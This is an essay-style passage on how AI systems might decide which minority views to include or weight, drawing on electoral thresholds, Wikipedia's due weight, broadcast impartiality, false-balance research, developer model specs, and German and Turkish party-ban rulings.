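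Readers' limited attention is a better reason for a cutoff, but a fixed percentage doesn't change with how much room an answer has. If there are only five views and each takes two sentences, most readers can read all five.

Too many views can also fragment an answer. A list of twenty positions may leave readers unable to tell which disagreements matter, even if they have time to read it. The German rulings suggest that a developer making this argument should show, rather than assume, that including one more small view leaves readers with a worse understanding of the debate. The developer should also check whether grouping similar views would solve the problem without excluding anyone, as the European Parliament's political groups do for small parties.

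The ruling on the CSU supports counting allied groups together, such as the 60 and the 30 if they share a sentence about freedom of conscience. The answer would already contain that sentence, so excluding the 30 from it would save no space.

Thresholds also change how politicians and voters behave. Parties merge to get over them, and voters desert parties that seem likely to miss them. This may be good for a parliament if it produces a few broad parties, but people are less likely to adapt in this way to a chatbot's cutoff. Most people who hold a rare view will never learn that the cutoff exists, so they can't join forces to pass it. Organised campaigns could, for example by submitting many comments to a public consultation, which would give their views an advantage over equally common views with no campaign behind them.

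Steerable pluralism is roughly comparable to the ways around Turkey's threshold, since a user who has heard of a view can ask for it even if the chatbot's usual answer leaves it out.

### Results and seats

Countries apply electoral thresholds when they allocate seats, not when they report votes. Germany's official results list 22 parties that won no seats, some with 0.0% of the vote after rounding. Leaving these parties out would make the results less accurate, and few people would argue that including them fragments the electorate.

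A summary of public comments is more like the results table than the parliament, so it should report how little support a small group has instead of leaving the group out. If space is short, the summary can combine the smallest views in one line and give their total, as the German table does with its 13.7% for other parties. Readers then know how much detail the summary has left out.

A default rule is closer to a government decision, because it applies to everyone who uses the system. But a 5% threshold is little help here either. The developer can use it to decide which groups should be heard before choosing the rule, but not to choose between two incompatible rules.

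### A 5% threshold and a quota compared

In the population of 1,000, a 5% threshold is 50 people, so the group of 60 passes and the group of 30 fails, however long the output is. Under the Droop quota, the result depends on the number of places.

| Group | 5% threshold | Droop, 4 places | Droop, 8 places | Droop, 19 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | Passes | Has a claim | Has a claim | Has a claim |
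| 270 | Passes | Has a claim | Has a claim | Has a claim |
| 120 | Passes | No claim | Has a claim | Has a claim |
| 60 | Passes | No claim | No claim | Has a claim |
| 30 | Fails | No claim | No claim | No claim |

A 5% threshold gives the same result as the Droop quota for 19 places, which is 1/(19 + 1), except that a group of exactly 50 people meets the threshold but not the quota. For shorter outputs, the fixed percentage is more generous than the quota to the group of 60, even when the output lacks room for every group that passes.

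A strict 5% threshold is harsher on the group of 30 than the quota is, because it excludes them even if the developer has no better use for the space.

A cutoff frees more space when an output gives each view equal space than when it divides space by group size. In a 200-word summary with proportional space, the group of 30 would get six words. Excluding it and sharing those words proportionally among the others would raise the group of 520 from 104 words to about 107 and the group of 60 from 12 to about 12.4. With equal space, the group of 30 would get 40 words, and excluding it would give each of the other four groups ten more.

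A fixed percentage works better as a guarantee that views with enough support will be included than as a rule excluding the rest. A developer could promise that a long summary will mention every view with at least 5% support, and remain free to mention less popular ones. People outside the company would know the figure in advance, and the developer couldn't raise it to leave out an inconvenient group by shortening the output. If each person holds one view, the summary would need room for up to 20 views.

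### Voting advice in the Netherlands

Elections also let researchers check AI systems, because parties publish their positions and vote counts show how much support each party has. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) compared four well-known chatbots with two established online voting guides before the October 2025 election in *AP warns* (2025). In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80%.

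Chatbots ranked the PVV first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA first in 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The Dutch privacy watchdog said these two parties absorbed preferences for any right-wing or left-wing party, respectively. Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* reports that polls gave them just over a third of the vote together, so the chatbots recommended them far more often than people planned to vote for them.

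Security Management reports that four other parties, the BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK, almost never came first. Small size might explain this for the three that won only three or four of the 150 seats, but not for the CDA, a centre-right party that won 18 seats, or 12%. A view can therefore have support well above any plausible threshold and still be nearly absent from AI outputs.

Vote shares are also the wrong standard for this task. Someone who describes their opinions and asks which party fits them wants an accurate match, even if that party has 2% support. The authority found that chatbots almost never named some parties, even when a user's answers exactly matched those parties' positions. This is a failure of steerable pluralism. A model that recommended every party in proportion to its votes would fail in the same way, because its recommendations would not depend on the user's opinions.

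AI voting advice could matter most for young voters. In a survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all of the most popular chatbots in Denmark tended to favour certain parties when asked for such advice.

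### Writing assistance in Sweden

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied a less direct kind of influence. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, they asked six models to write essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts about 107 political proposals, such as adopting the euro. Each request had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. The models produced about 148,000 texts.

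Another model scored each text from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against). The researchers then compared the average scores for neutral requests with party positions on 97 of the proposals. A party scored +2 if it agreed completely with a proposal, +1 if it partly agreed, −1 if it partly disagreed and −2 if it disagreed completely.

The Social Democrats, the largest party, were closest to all six models, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points. But the gaps between parties were small, and none was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. xAI's Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates as to the Social Democrats. It differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

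Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a sign that most models keep to the centre, but the measure makes that hard to tell. A text that presents both sides equally scores 0, and no party can score 0. A perfectly balanced model would therefore be at least one point from every party on every proposal, and closest overall to whichever party chose the milder answers most often. ChatGPT's model is the nearest to this case, with mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

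An average can also hide one-sided texts. When Grok wrote about introducing a third legal gender, 11 texts gave only arguments in favour, 20 gave only arguments against and 25 were neutral. The average of about −0.46 looks like mild opposition, but a user who asked once might have received a text that gave only one side's arguments.

The comparison included only the eight parties in the Swedish parliament. Sweden's 4% threshold therefore determined which parties the researchers measured, although they were studying writing assistance and not the distribution of seats. A model could have omitted every smaller party's position without affecting the party results.

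## Rules that count evidence and sources instead of people

Quotas, proportional shares and electoral thresholds depend on how many people hold a view. Encyclopedia editors and news broadcasters mostly give a view space according to its standing among sources they consider reliable, a practice known as due weight. Under this rule, a position with a few dozen defenders may get a paragraph while a belief that millions of people hold gets no space.

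### Due weight on Wikipedia

The best-known version of the rule governs Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write. Jimmy Wales, one of its two founders, set out three tiers in September 2003:

- If a majority holds a view, editors should find it easy to support from commonly accepted reference works.
- If a significant minority holds it, they should find it easy to name prominent adherents.
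- If an extremely small minority holds it, it does not belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in a side article.

Under Wikipedia's policy, editors assign a view to a tier according to how common it is in reliable sources, and disregard how common it is among the general public or among themselves. No percentage separates the tiers. A school of thought with fifty members can count as a significant minority if several of them are well-known scholars, and can rank above a belief with two million adherents that nobody has defended in a reputable publication.

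Views with better evidence usually have more support in the sources, but not always. Wales wrote that an extremely small minority's view should stay out even if it is true and an editor can prove it. Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, as quoted in *Neutrality does not mean relativism*, groups "plausible but currently unaccepted theories" with conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, as ideas that should not gain legitimacy from a comparison with accepted scholarship. A correct new theory therefore has to wait until specialists take it up.

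The weight a view gets also depends on the subject of the page. Wikipedia's article on the Earth doesn't discuss people who now think the planet is flat, but a separate article does. A chatbot can make the same distinction between a question about the shape of the Earth and a question about what flat-Earth believers think.

### Due impartiality in broadcasting

Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, requires television and radio news to show due impartiality. Its Broadcasting Code defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, so broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or cover every argument. On major political controversies and current public policy, they must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give those views due weight, either in one programme or across clearly linked ones. Ofcom doesn't define "significant"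 by a number of people.

During elections, Ofcom does require broadcasters to take account of evidence of a party's past or current support when deciding how much coverage to give it. They must also consider covering parties and independent candidates with significant views. This makes sense because elections are partly about how many people support each party, whereas the number of people who believe in a medical treatment has no bearing on whether it works.

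The BBC follows the same principle but has had trouble applying it to science. In a 2011 review for the BBC's governing body, the geneticist Steve Jones criticised its science coverage for giving too much attention to marginal opinion. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that impartial coverage did not require outright deniers of climate change, any more than a sports report requires someone to deny the score. The same year, Ofcom found that the BBC's *Today* programme had broken the rules on accuracy because its presenter had not sufficiently challenged Nigel Lawson, a former finance minister, when he said that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous decade. A broadcaster can interview a dissenter, but it remains responsible for the accuracy of what it broadcasts.

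The allowance for linked programmes is harder to apply to AI. A broadcaster can tell viewers that next week's episode will present another side, but a developer who spreads views across thousands of separate answers has no similar way to link them.

### False balance

Journalists call it false balance when a report gives two positions similar space although the evidence strongly favors one. Suppose 97 of 100 specialists accept a claim and three reject it. A report that quotes one specialist from each side gives the dissenters half the quotations, nearly 17 times their share of the specialists.

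Dixon and Clarke tested how two-sided coverage affects readers in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013). They randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles: one with claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only claims against a link, one with only claims for it, and one on an unrelated topic. Readers of the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. The analysis suggested that they were less certain because they believed experts were divided.

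Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that stating how many experts are on each side doesn't fully prevent comments from one expert on each side from distorting people's perception of consensus. Everyone in the experiments saw a complete count of how a panel of experts had divided on an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts in general, and their ratings distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where agreement was strong.

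In *Neutralizing Misinformation Through Inoculation* (2017), Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker found that an article giving climate contrarians and climate scientists an equal voice lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement. Explaining the misleading technique beforehand, or stressing the consensus, countered this effect.

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy was also to state each view's level of support, but Koehler's result suggests that a chatbot should do more than add percentages to two paragraphs of equal length. It could open with the consensus, give the dissent less room, and explain why most specialists reject it. None of these experiments used a chatbot, and a chatbot's answer might work differently because the reader can ask which side is right.

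### A false belief and a rare moral view

In the population of 1,000, 200 people (20%) wrongly believe that childhood vaccines cause autism, and the group of 30 (3%) believes that eating animal products is wrong. The table applies the rules to each group, assuming that its members share a statement.

| Rule | False belief, 200 people | Moral view, 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Hare or Droop quota, 8 places | One place | No claim |
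| 5% threshold | Passes | Fails |
| Proportional share of 200 words | 40 words | 6 words |
| Proportional share of repeated answers | 1 in 5 | 3 in 100 |
| Due weight | No place as a live position | A place as a minority position |

#### The false belief

Every headcount rule ranks the false belief above the moral view, and due weight reverses that order. Researchers have tested the vaccine claim thoroughly. Hviid and colleagues (2019), for instance, followed 657,461 Danish children and found no increased risk of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. An answer that gave the claim one place in eight, as a position a reasonable reader might adopt, would mislead people. It would be just as misleading if 600 people believed the claim instead of 200.

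The number of people who hold a mistaken belief can still help determine whether an answer should address it, but how the answer describes the belief should depend on the evidence. If one reader in five is likely to hold the belief, the answer should probably mention it and explain what the studies found. If three people in 1,000 hold it, mentioning it may only confuse the others.

A user might also ask what people think about vaccines. The reliable sources for that question are opinion surveys, so applying due weight means counting people, and the answer should report the 20%. A summary of public comments should likewise report how many contain the false claim, and correct it.

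#### The moral view

The 30 do better under due weight because their view has a large literature and prominent defenders, such as the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues for something close to it. It also has far more support among professional philosophers than among the 1,000. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which about 18% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards veganism and about 27% towards vegetarianism, while 48% thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances. If philosophers were the reference population, vegans would pass the 12.5% Hare quota for an eight-place answer.

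It is doubtful whether philosophers are the right people to count. When medical researchers agree about a vaccine, their agreement is evidence because a study could have proved them wrong. No study can prove a moral philosopher wrong, and philosophers disagree about most of the questions they discuss. They do know which positions people have worked out and what reasons support them.

On questions of value, therefore, sources are a better guide to which views deserve a mention than to how much space each should get. The vegan view deserves a mention because someone has made a serious case for it that readers can examine. But a developer that gave it 18% of the words would be replacing the opinions of 1,000 people with those of a profession that few of them belong to.

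### Questions that mix facts and values

Many disputes can't be sorted into one kind or the other. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 want the government to stop requiring vaccination for school attendance, 150 because they think vaccines cause autism and 50 because they think the state should not compel medical treatment.

All 200 could approve the sentence "The government should end the requirement", so under either quota they have a claim to one of eight places. An editor following the evidence would reject the medical claim that 150 of them give as their reason. The other 50 object to compulsion, an argument that does not depend on any medical fact and that lawyers and ethicists take seriously. It is unclear whether that argument should get the space of 200 people or of 50. Counting all 200 gives extra space to an argument most of them never made, but counting only 50, which is exactly 5%, assumes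 that the others would change their minds once they knew the facts. Some would not, because people often have several reasons for a position and mention the one that seems strongest. Dislike of compulsion may also have made some of them readier to believe the medical claim.

In a summary of opinion, the developer can avoid the choice by reporting that 200 people want to end the requirement, stating how many gave each reason, and correcting the false one. It is harder to give a single answer on whether vaccination should be compulsory. It is probably best to present the argument about compulsion on its own merits and address autism separately, as a question of fact. That responds to the 150 people's worry without treating it as an argument.

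A question can sound factual even when one of its words contains a value judgment. In "Is nuclear power safe?", "safe" means that the risk is acceptable. Engineers and epidemiologists can estimate how many people an accident would harm, but they have no special authority on how much harm to accept in return for electricity. A small group that demands much lower risk can disagree on that judgment without making any factual mistake.

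Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, objects that accuracy alone does not make an answer neutral, because a writer can deceive people using only true facts. Evidence can confirm that each statement is correct without showing that the facts were selected fairly. Stray instead proposes maximum equal approval, the standard behind the PARETO study.

In that study, Stray and colleagues kept to policy questions driven by values, such as whether people favour a carbon tax, and avoided purely factual ones, such as whether climate change is occurring. But the case for a carbon tax relies on climate change occurring. Someone who denies it may dislike any answer that takes it for granted, so a developer trying to equalise approval could get closer to that goal by leaving the climate science vague. To prevent this, the developer would have to settle the factual premises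 by evidence first and seek equal approval only for the rest of the answer.

### Expert communities also exclude people

Due weight transfers power from the public to whoever decides which sources are reliable. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger shows that its policy has moved in this direction by comparing two versions. His January 2002 draft committed editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute", while today's wording covers only significant views "that have been published by reliable sources".

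Rules that count sources most disadvantage groups with little access to publishing. In 2011 a project funded by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, recorded people in India and South Africa describing local games and customs that no printed source covered. The knowledge was common in their villages, but an editor who relied on publications could not have cited it. A religious community of 30 that passes on its teaching by word of mouth has the same problem, while a group of 30 university lecturers can publish its views and then be counted.

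Experts can also be wrong about a minority for decades. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. An AI system built in 1965 to follow the leading medical sources would have presented it as an illness and treated the view of gay people who considered themselves healthy as fringe.

A headcount would hardly have helped them, since few people were openly gay and most of the public disapproved of them, but evidence offered a way to challenge the experts. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay men and 30 straight men who took standard personality tests. Experienced clinicians who read the results without knowing which men were gay could not tell the two groups apart. An editor in 1965 who judged the claim that homosexuality was an illness by the quality of the studies behind it would have found the official position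 much weaker than its standing suggested.

This is a good but partial reply to the objection. The classification changed sixteen years after Hooker's study, and the change also required protests by the people psychiatrists had labelled as ill. Such delays harm excluded groups. An AI developer can reduce this harm by treating a group's members as reliable sources on what they believe and how they live, whatever their academic standing. It can also have the model examine the studies as well as the reputation of those who cite them. Wikipedia forbids its editors to publish their own analysis, but a capable language model can read a disputed study and explain its weaknesses. However, if a widely used model wrongly contradicts the experts, millions of people may receive the same mistake, so it should still report what most specialists think and say plainly where its own reading differs.

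### OpenAI's Model Spec

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) separated factual from moral questions in much the way described above. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model was to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral one, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it was generally to present laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. Asked whether slavery should be legal, the model was to answer that slavery is wrong, however many people might disagree. (Separate rules restricted hateful content and violent extremism.)

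The edition set no minimum size for including a view. It required a fair description of "significant views", particularly those with support in reliable sources, and attention in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support can conflict. For example, 20% of people accept the false belief about vaccines, which has almost no evidential support. The rule for factual questions settles that case, but no comparable rule settles the moral question of veganism. The vegan view deserves about 3% of the attention if "acceptance" means acceptance by the public, and about 18% if it means acceptance by philosophers.

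The document's examples didn't resolve this. The sample answers on taxing the wealthy and on affirmative action each gave one position for and one against, so they didn't show developers when to add a third. OpenAI also counted "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a possible way to steer users towards an agenda. Every short answer omits some viewpoints, so the rule needs a way to tell a biased omission from an unavoidable one.

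In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 that it had reorganised the Model Spec around five values. These include honesty and human agency, and under human agency OpenAI commits to respecting people's freedom to form their own views. Objectivity remains a strong default, according to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a Taiwanese news report that mentions no minimum size for a view. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, but criticised many of the new examples for having answers that are too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Whether to include a view with 3% support is one such case. Even a precise rule would not yet guarantee that models follow it, because OpenAI acknowledges, as Constantin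 reports, that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec.

### Anthropic's constitution and its test

Anthropic also relies on the state of the evidence and on reasonable disagreement. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to hold back its own opinions mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as on abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it, and Anthropic specifically warns against false balance. The constitution doesn't set a minimum number of people who must hold a view before Claude has to include it. One reasonable person could in principle show that a question is contested, but Anthropic doesn't specify how many are needed or who decides that they are reasonable.

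In November 2025 Anthropic published an evaluation of even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. Each pair contains two requests for help with the same subject, one from a left-leaning perspective and one from a right-leaning perspective, and another model grades whether the two replies are equally thorough and engaged. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. On a second measure, how often replies acknowledged opposing arguments, Opus 4.1 scored 46% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 28%.

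The test provides little information about how models treat small groups, because each topic has exactly two sides. A model could omit a third position from all 2,700 replies without losing a point for even-handedness. Stray and colleagues similarly criticize the evaluations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for considering only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, instead of people's positions on each issue, and for not asking people to rate the answers.

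### The US order on ideological neutrality

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

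Neither principle sets a number or requires developers to present any particular range of views. The order focuses on the developer's intent, so it covers a view that somebody deliberately suppressed but hardly touches one that disappeared because few raters held it. It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. That makes it harder to apply neutrally, since many Americans hold the views it labels as dogma and would count as one side of the dispute under any of the headcount rules.

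The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued the implementing guidance in December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and obtain information from suppliers, including an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. The guidance does not require suppliers to measure which views a model covers. A supplier could meet the requirements with a model that mentions only the two most widely held positions on a question of values, as long as nobody had designed it to favour an ideology.

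## Extremist positions: how harm changes the threshold

Harm can move the threshold in either direction, and a developer can't tell whom a view might hurt from how many people hold it or its standing among reliable sources. If ignoring a group would badly hurt its members, even five people may have a claim to have their view reflected, despite their small number. A developer may also have good reason not to support a view that half the population supports, if spreading it would badly hurt other people.

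### Weighing numbers against severity

Suppose an office's AI assistant shows every employee's location to all their colleagues by default. Of 1,000 employees, 995 find this mildly useful. The other five object because each has a violent former partner at the same firm. They are only 0.5% of the staff, and no quota can help them because the assistant can have only one default setting.

A simple stakes calculation multiplies the number of people affected by the severity of the effect on each. If the assistant stopped sharing locations by default, each of the 995 would have to switch the feature on. That slight inconvenience counts as 1 unit, and the danger to each of the five counts as 1,000.

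- Harm from keeping the default: 5 × 1,000 = 5,000
- Harm from changing it: 995 × 1 = 995

The total harm to the five is about five times the total harm to the 995. In general, a group with a share p of the population outweighs everyone else if the harm to each member is more than (1 − p)/p times the harm to each person outside it.

| Group's share | How many times as severe its harm must be |
|---|---|
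| 12% | 7.3 |
| 6% | 15.7 |
| 3% | 32.3 |
| 0.5% | 199 |

The same arithmetic can count against a large group. Suppose 600 people in a population of 1,000 want to expel 50 of their neighbours, and each of the 600 would get a little satisfaction from it. The total harm outweighs the total satisfaction if expulsion is more than 12 times as bad for each neighbour as it is pleasant for each supporter.

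These sums are useful for showing that a small share doesn't settle the matter, but they are an unreliable decision rule. Nobody can measure the units, and a group that wants more influence has a reason to exaggerate its harm. Small changes in the estimates can also reverse the result. If the chance that the former partners would use the location feature were only one in ten, the expected harm to the five would fall to 500, and the default would stay.

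Adding up small inconveniences causes a deeper problem. If the firm grew to 100,000 employees and the same five were still the only ones in danger, the sum would be 5,000 against 99,995. The total would now favour keeping the default, although nothing had changed for the five. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objected to this kind of adding in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thought they should do so however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as the technician's. Comparing people one at a time protects the five employees at a firm of any size and needs no invented units, but it gives less guidance when people on both sides face serious harm.

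The calculation also counts satisfactions that arguably deserve no weight. The 600 supporters would enjoy being rid of their neighbours, and with enough supporters, that enjoyment could justify the neighbours' expulsion. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's attachment to their own opinion and another person's offence at it are not on a par, just as an owner's wish to keep a purse and a thief's wish to take it are not. A developer who follows Mill would count threats to people's safety, liberty or livelihood, but not distress at how others live or what they think.

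### Mill's single dissenter

Mill's central claim in *On Liberty*, the harm principle, is that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The principle gives opinions almost complete protection, regardless of how many people hold them. Mill wrote that if everyone but one person agreed, they would have no more right to silence that person than that person would have to silence them.

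Mill opposed silencing opinions because he thought it hurts the people who disagree with them even more than those who hold them. Those who disagree lose the chance to correct a mistake if the dissenter is right, and the clearer understanding that comes from answering an objection if the dissenter is wrong. He thought that, most often, each side has part of the truth.

This protection ends at incitement. Mill's example was the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. A newspaper may print it, but the state may punish someone who delivers it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The opinion and the number of people who hold it are the same in both cases, but the mob is more likely to act on it at once.

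Mill was writing about punishment and social pressure, so his argument does not require a 200-word answer to include every dissenting view. Omitting a view does not silence anyone as long as people can find it elsewhere or ask for it. His argument does count against a system that refuses to discuss a view at all, however few people hold it.

Incitement is harder for a chatbot to recognise than for a police officer, because the chatbot usually can't tell whether its user is a historian or the leader of a mob. Sometimes the request makes the user's role clear, as when someone asks for a placard for tonight's crowd outside a named dealer's house.

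### Containing views that reject other people's freedom

Mill's limit depends on what a particular act of speech will cause. John Rawls was more concerned with what the holders of a view would do if they had power. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that free people will always disagree about religion and morality, and that most of their views are reasonable. A view is unreasonable if it rejects basic democratic freedoms, for example because its holders would use the state to suppress other reasonable views. This test does not depend on whether a view is odd, mistaken, popular or carefully argued.

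Rawls expected unreasonable doctrines to exist permanently and thought a free society had to contain them, "like war and disease". But the earlier *A Theory of Justice* (1971) allows an intolerant sect to be restricted only when others have good reason to believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Rawls hoped that a small intolerant sect would gradually come to value the freedoms it enjoyed. A sect that starts out strong or grows quickly may not have time to change, so size can make restriction easier to justify.

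The philosopher Jonathan Quong defended containment in *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004). He argues that a society has to justify its basic rules only to people who accept that citizens are free and equal. People who reject this keep the ordinary rights of citizens, but those rights do not cover attempts to destroy the freedom and equality they exist to protect. Applied to AI, this would mean that someone who supports expelling the neighbours can still expect help with a tax return, but the movement for expulsion is not entitled to have the assistant promote its aims. The weak point is that someone has to decide who is unreasonable, and people in power may be tempted to apply the label to their critics.

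The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe warned in *On the Political* (2005) that exclusion can backfire. She argued that when the main parties hardly differ and treat their remaining opponents as evil, people who feel unheard turn to movements that attack democracy. One of her examples was Austria, where the two largest parties governed together for long periods and the far-right Freedom Party presented itself as the voice of everyone they had shut out. Mouffe wanted opponents to treat each other as legitimate adversaries instead of enemies to destroy.

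Mouffe nevertheless accepted that a democracy cannot treat those who reject its basic institutions as legitimate adversaries. She disagreed with Rawls partly about how to justify excluding them. She regarded their exclusion as a political decision that people should be able to challenge, and criticised Rawls for presenting it as a demand of morality or reason.

The evidence is unclear on whether excluding a movement weakens or strengthens it. In 2023 the domestic intelligence agency of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt classified the state branch of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, as confirmed extremist. The AfD had won 20.8% of the vote there in 2021, and Xinhua (2026) reports that it won 43.8% in September 2026. The increase could be the backlash that Mouffe feared, but the party also gained support in states where its branch had no such label. In Die Zeit's *Politologe*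 (2026), a political scientist says that classifying the AfD has only a limited effect on voters.

### Party bans and the size of a threat

Under Germany's principle of militant democracy, the state may act against people who would use democratic freedoms to abolish democracy. The constitution allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. According to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026), the Court has banned only two parties in 75 years: a successor to the Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

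In January 2017 the Court declined to ban the NPD, a neo-Nazi party. The judges found that it wanted to replace the democratic order with a state based on ethnic descent, in violation of human dignity. Those aims would have been enough for a ban, but the party had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament, and the Court saw no concrete evidence that it could succeed. This was a change from 1956, when the Court banned the Communists without asking whether they could succeed.

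Later in 2017 the legislature created a milder sanction, which lets the Court cut off a party's state funding even if the party has no chance of achieving its aims. In January 2024 the Court cut off funding for six years to the same party, which was too small to ban. The party, by then called Die Heimat, had won 0.1% of the vote in the 2021 federal election.

*Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003) concerned a much larger party. Refah, an Islamist party, had come first in Turkey's 1995 election with about 21% of the vote and led the government from 1996. A poll in early 1997 put its support at 38%. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in 1998, and the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the decision. The judges relied on statements in which Refah's leaders supported separate legal systems for different religions, called for Islamic law and left open the use of force. They held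 that a state need not wait for such a party to take power and begin carrying out its plans. Critics objected that the ruling relied heavily on speeches, some several years old, and gave too little weight to what Refah had done in office.

Under a quota, a larger group has a stronger claim to a place. In these rulings, greater support made a party more dangerous, so a ban was easier to justify. The two principles conflict only if a developer treats reporting a view and promoting it as a single decision. As an extremist movement grows, readers have more reason to know about it, so a developer can give it more coverage and still decline to argue for it.

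A chatbot declining to promote a movement is more like the funding decision than a ban. Die Heimat can still campaign and stand in elections without public money, and a movement can still make its own case without a chatbot's help. A developer therefore does not need to show that a movement is close to power before declining to help it. But if a widely used model refused even to discuss the movement, that would be closer to a ban, and the developer should need stronger reasons.

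### A disputed label for a large party

The Saxony-Anhalt classification covers one branch of the AfD. The status of the national party, which won 20.8% of the vote in the 2025 federal election, is still before the courts. In May 2025 Germany's federal domestic intelligence agency upgraded it from a suspected case to "confirmed right-wing extremist". *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), a press release from the administrative court in Cologne (Verwaltungsgericht Köln), gives the agency's grounds. The agency said that the party's prevailing idea of the German people rests on ethnic descent. It argued that this leads the AfD to disparage whole groups, especially migrants and Muslims, in violation of their human dignity.

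The AfD sued, and in February 2026 the court ordered the agency to suspend the label until the court rules on the main case. According to Knauth's *Köln* (2026), the judges were sufficiently certain that some efforts within the party are directed against the democratic order, but did not find that these efforts shape the party as a whole. The main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027. Until then the agency may treat the AfD as a suspected case.

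Both sides claim to be protecting democracy. *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD* (Shelton and Hallam, 2026) reports that the party's co-leader, Alice Weidel, called the order a win for democracy and the rule of law. The party's lawyer argued that the conduct of a few members can't justify banning a whole party. *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (n-tv, 2026) reports that at least 1,051 jurists signed an open letter demanding that politicians start ban proceedings at once. The jurists accuse the AfD of pursuing policies that violate human dignity and the principle of democracy.

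Some of the disagreement over banning the AfD is about tactics. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* describes a proposal by senior politicians Cem Özdemir and Boris Pistorius to focus proceedings on four eastern state branches. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski replies that other parties should confront the AfD's arguments instead of removing it from the competition, and that a ban would leave its voters' concerns about migration and security in place. The Bavarian politician Markus Söder fears that proceedings would make the party a martyr. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 people, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

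If a user asks whether the AfD is extremist, a chatbot can report the agency's classification, the grounds for it, the court's interim order and the party's response. It should not present either answer as settled law while the case continues. It can also distinguish the national party from its Saxony-Anhalt branch, which has a separate classification.

The Cologne order also suggests that developers would do better to assess each statement separately than to label a whole group. Suppose the group of 270 all want less immigration, and 40 of them also want to expel citizens whose parents were born abroad. A developer who labelled the whole group extremist would exclude an ordinary policy position that 230 people hold without wanting expulsion. Labelling the group acceptable might count all 270 people as supporters of expulsion. Separate assessment avoids both mistakes. With eight places, the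 270 have a claim to a statement about immigration levels, while the 40 are below the quota, and their demand raises the question of harm. This approach does not help with a question about the party itself, and it can miss coded language that sounds moderate to outsiders.

### Describing, explaining, arguing and building in

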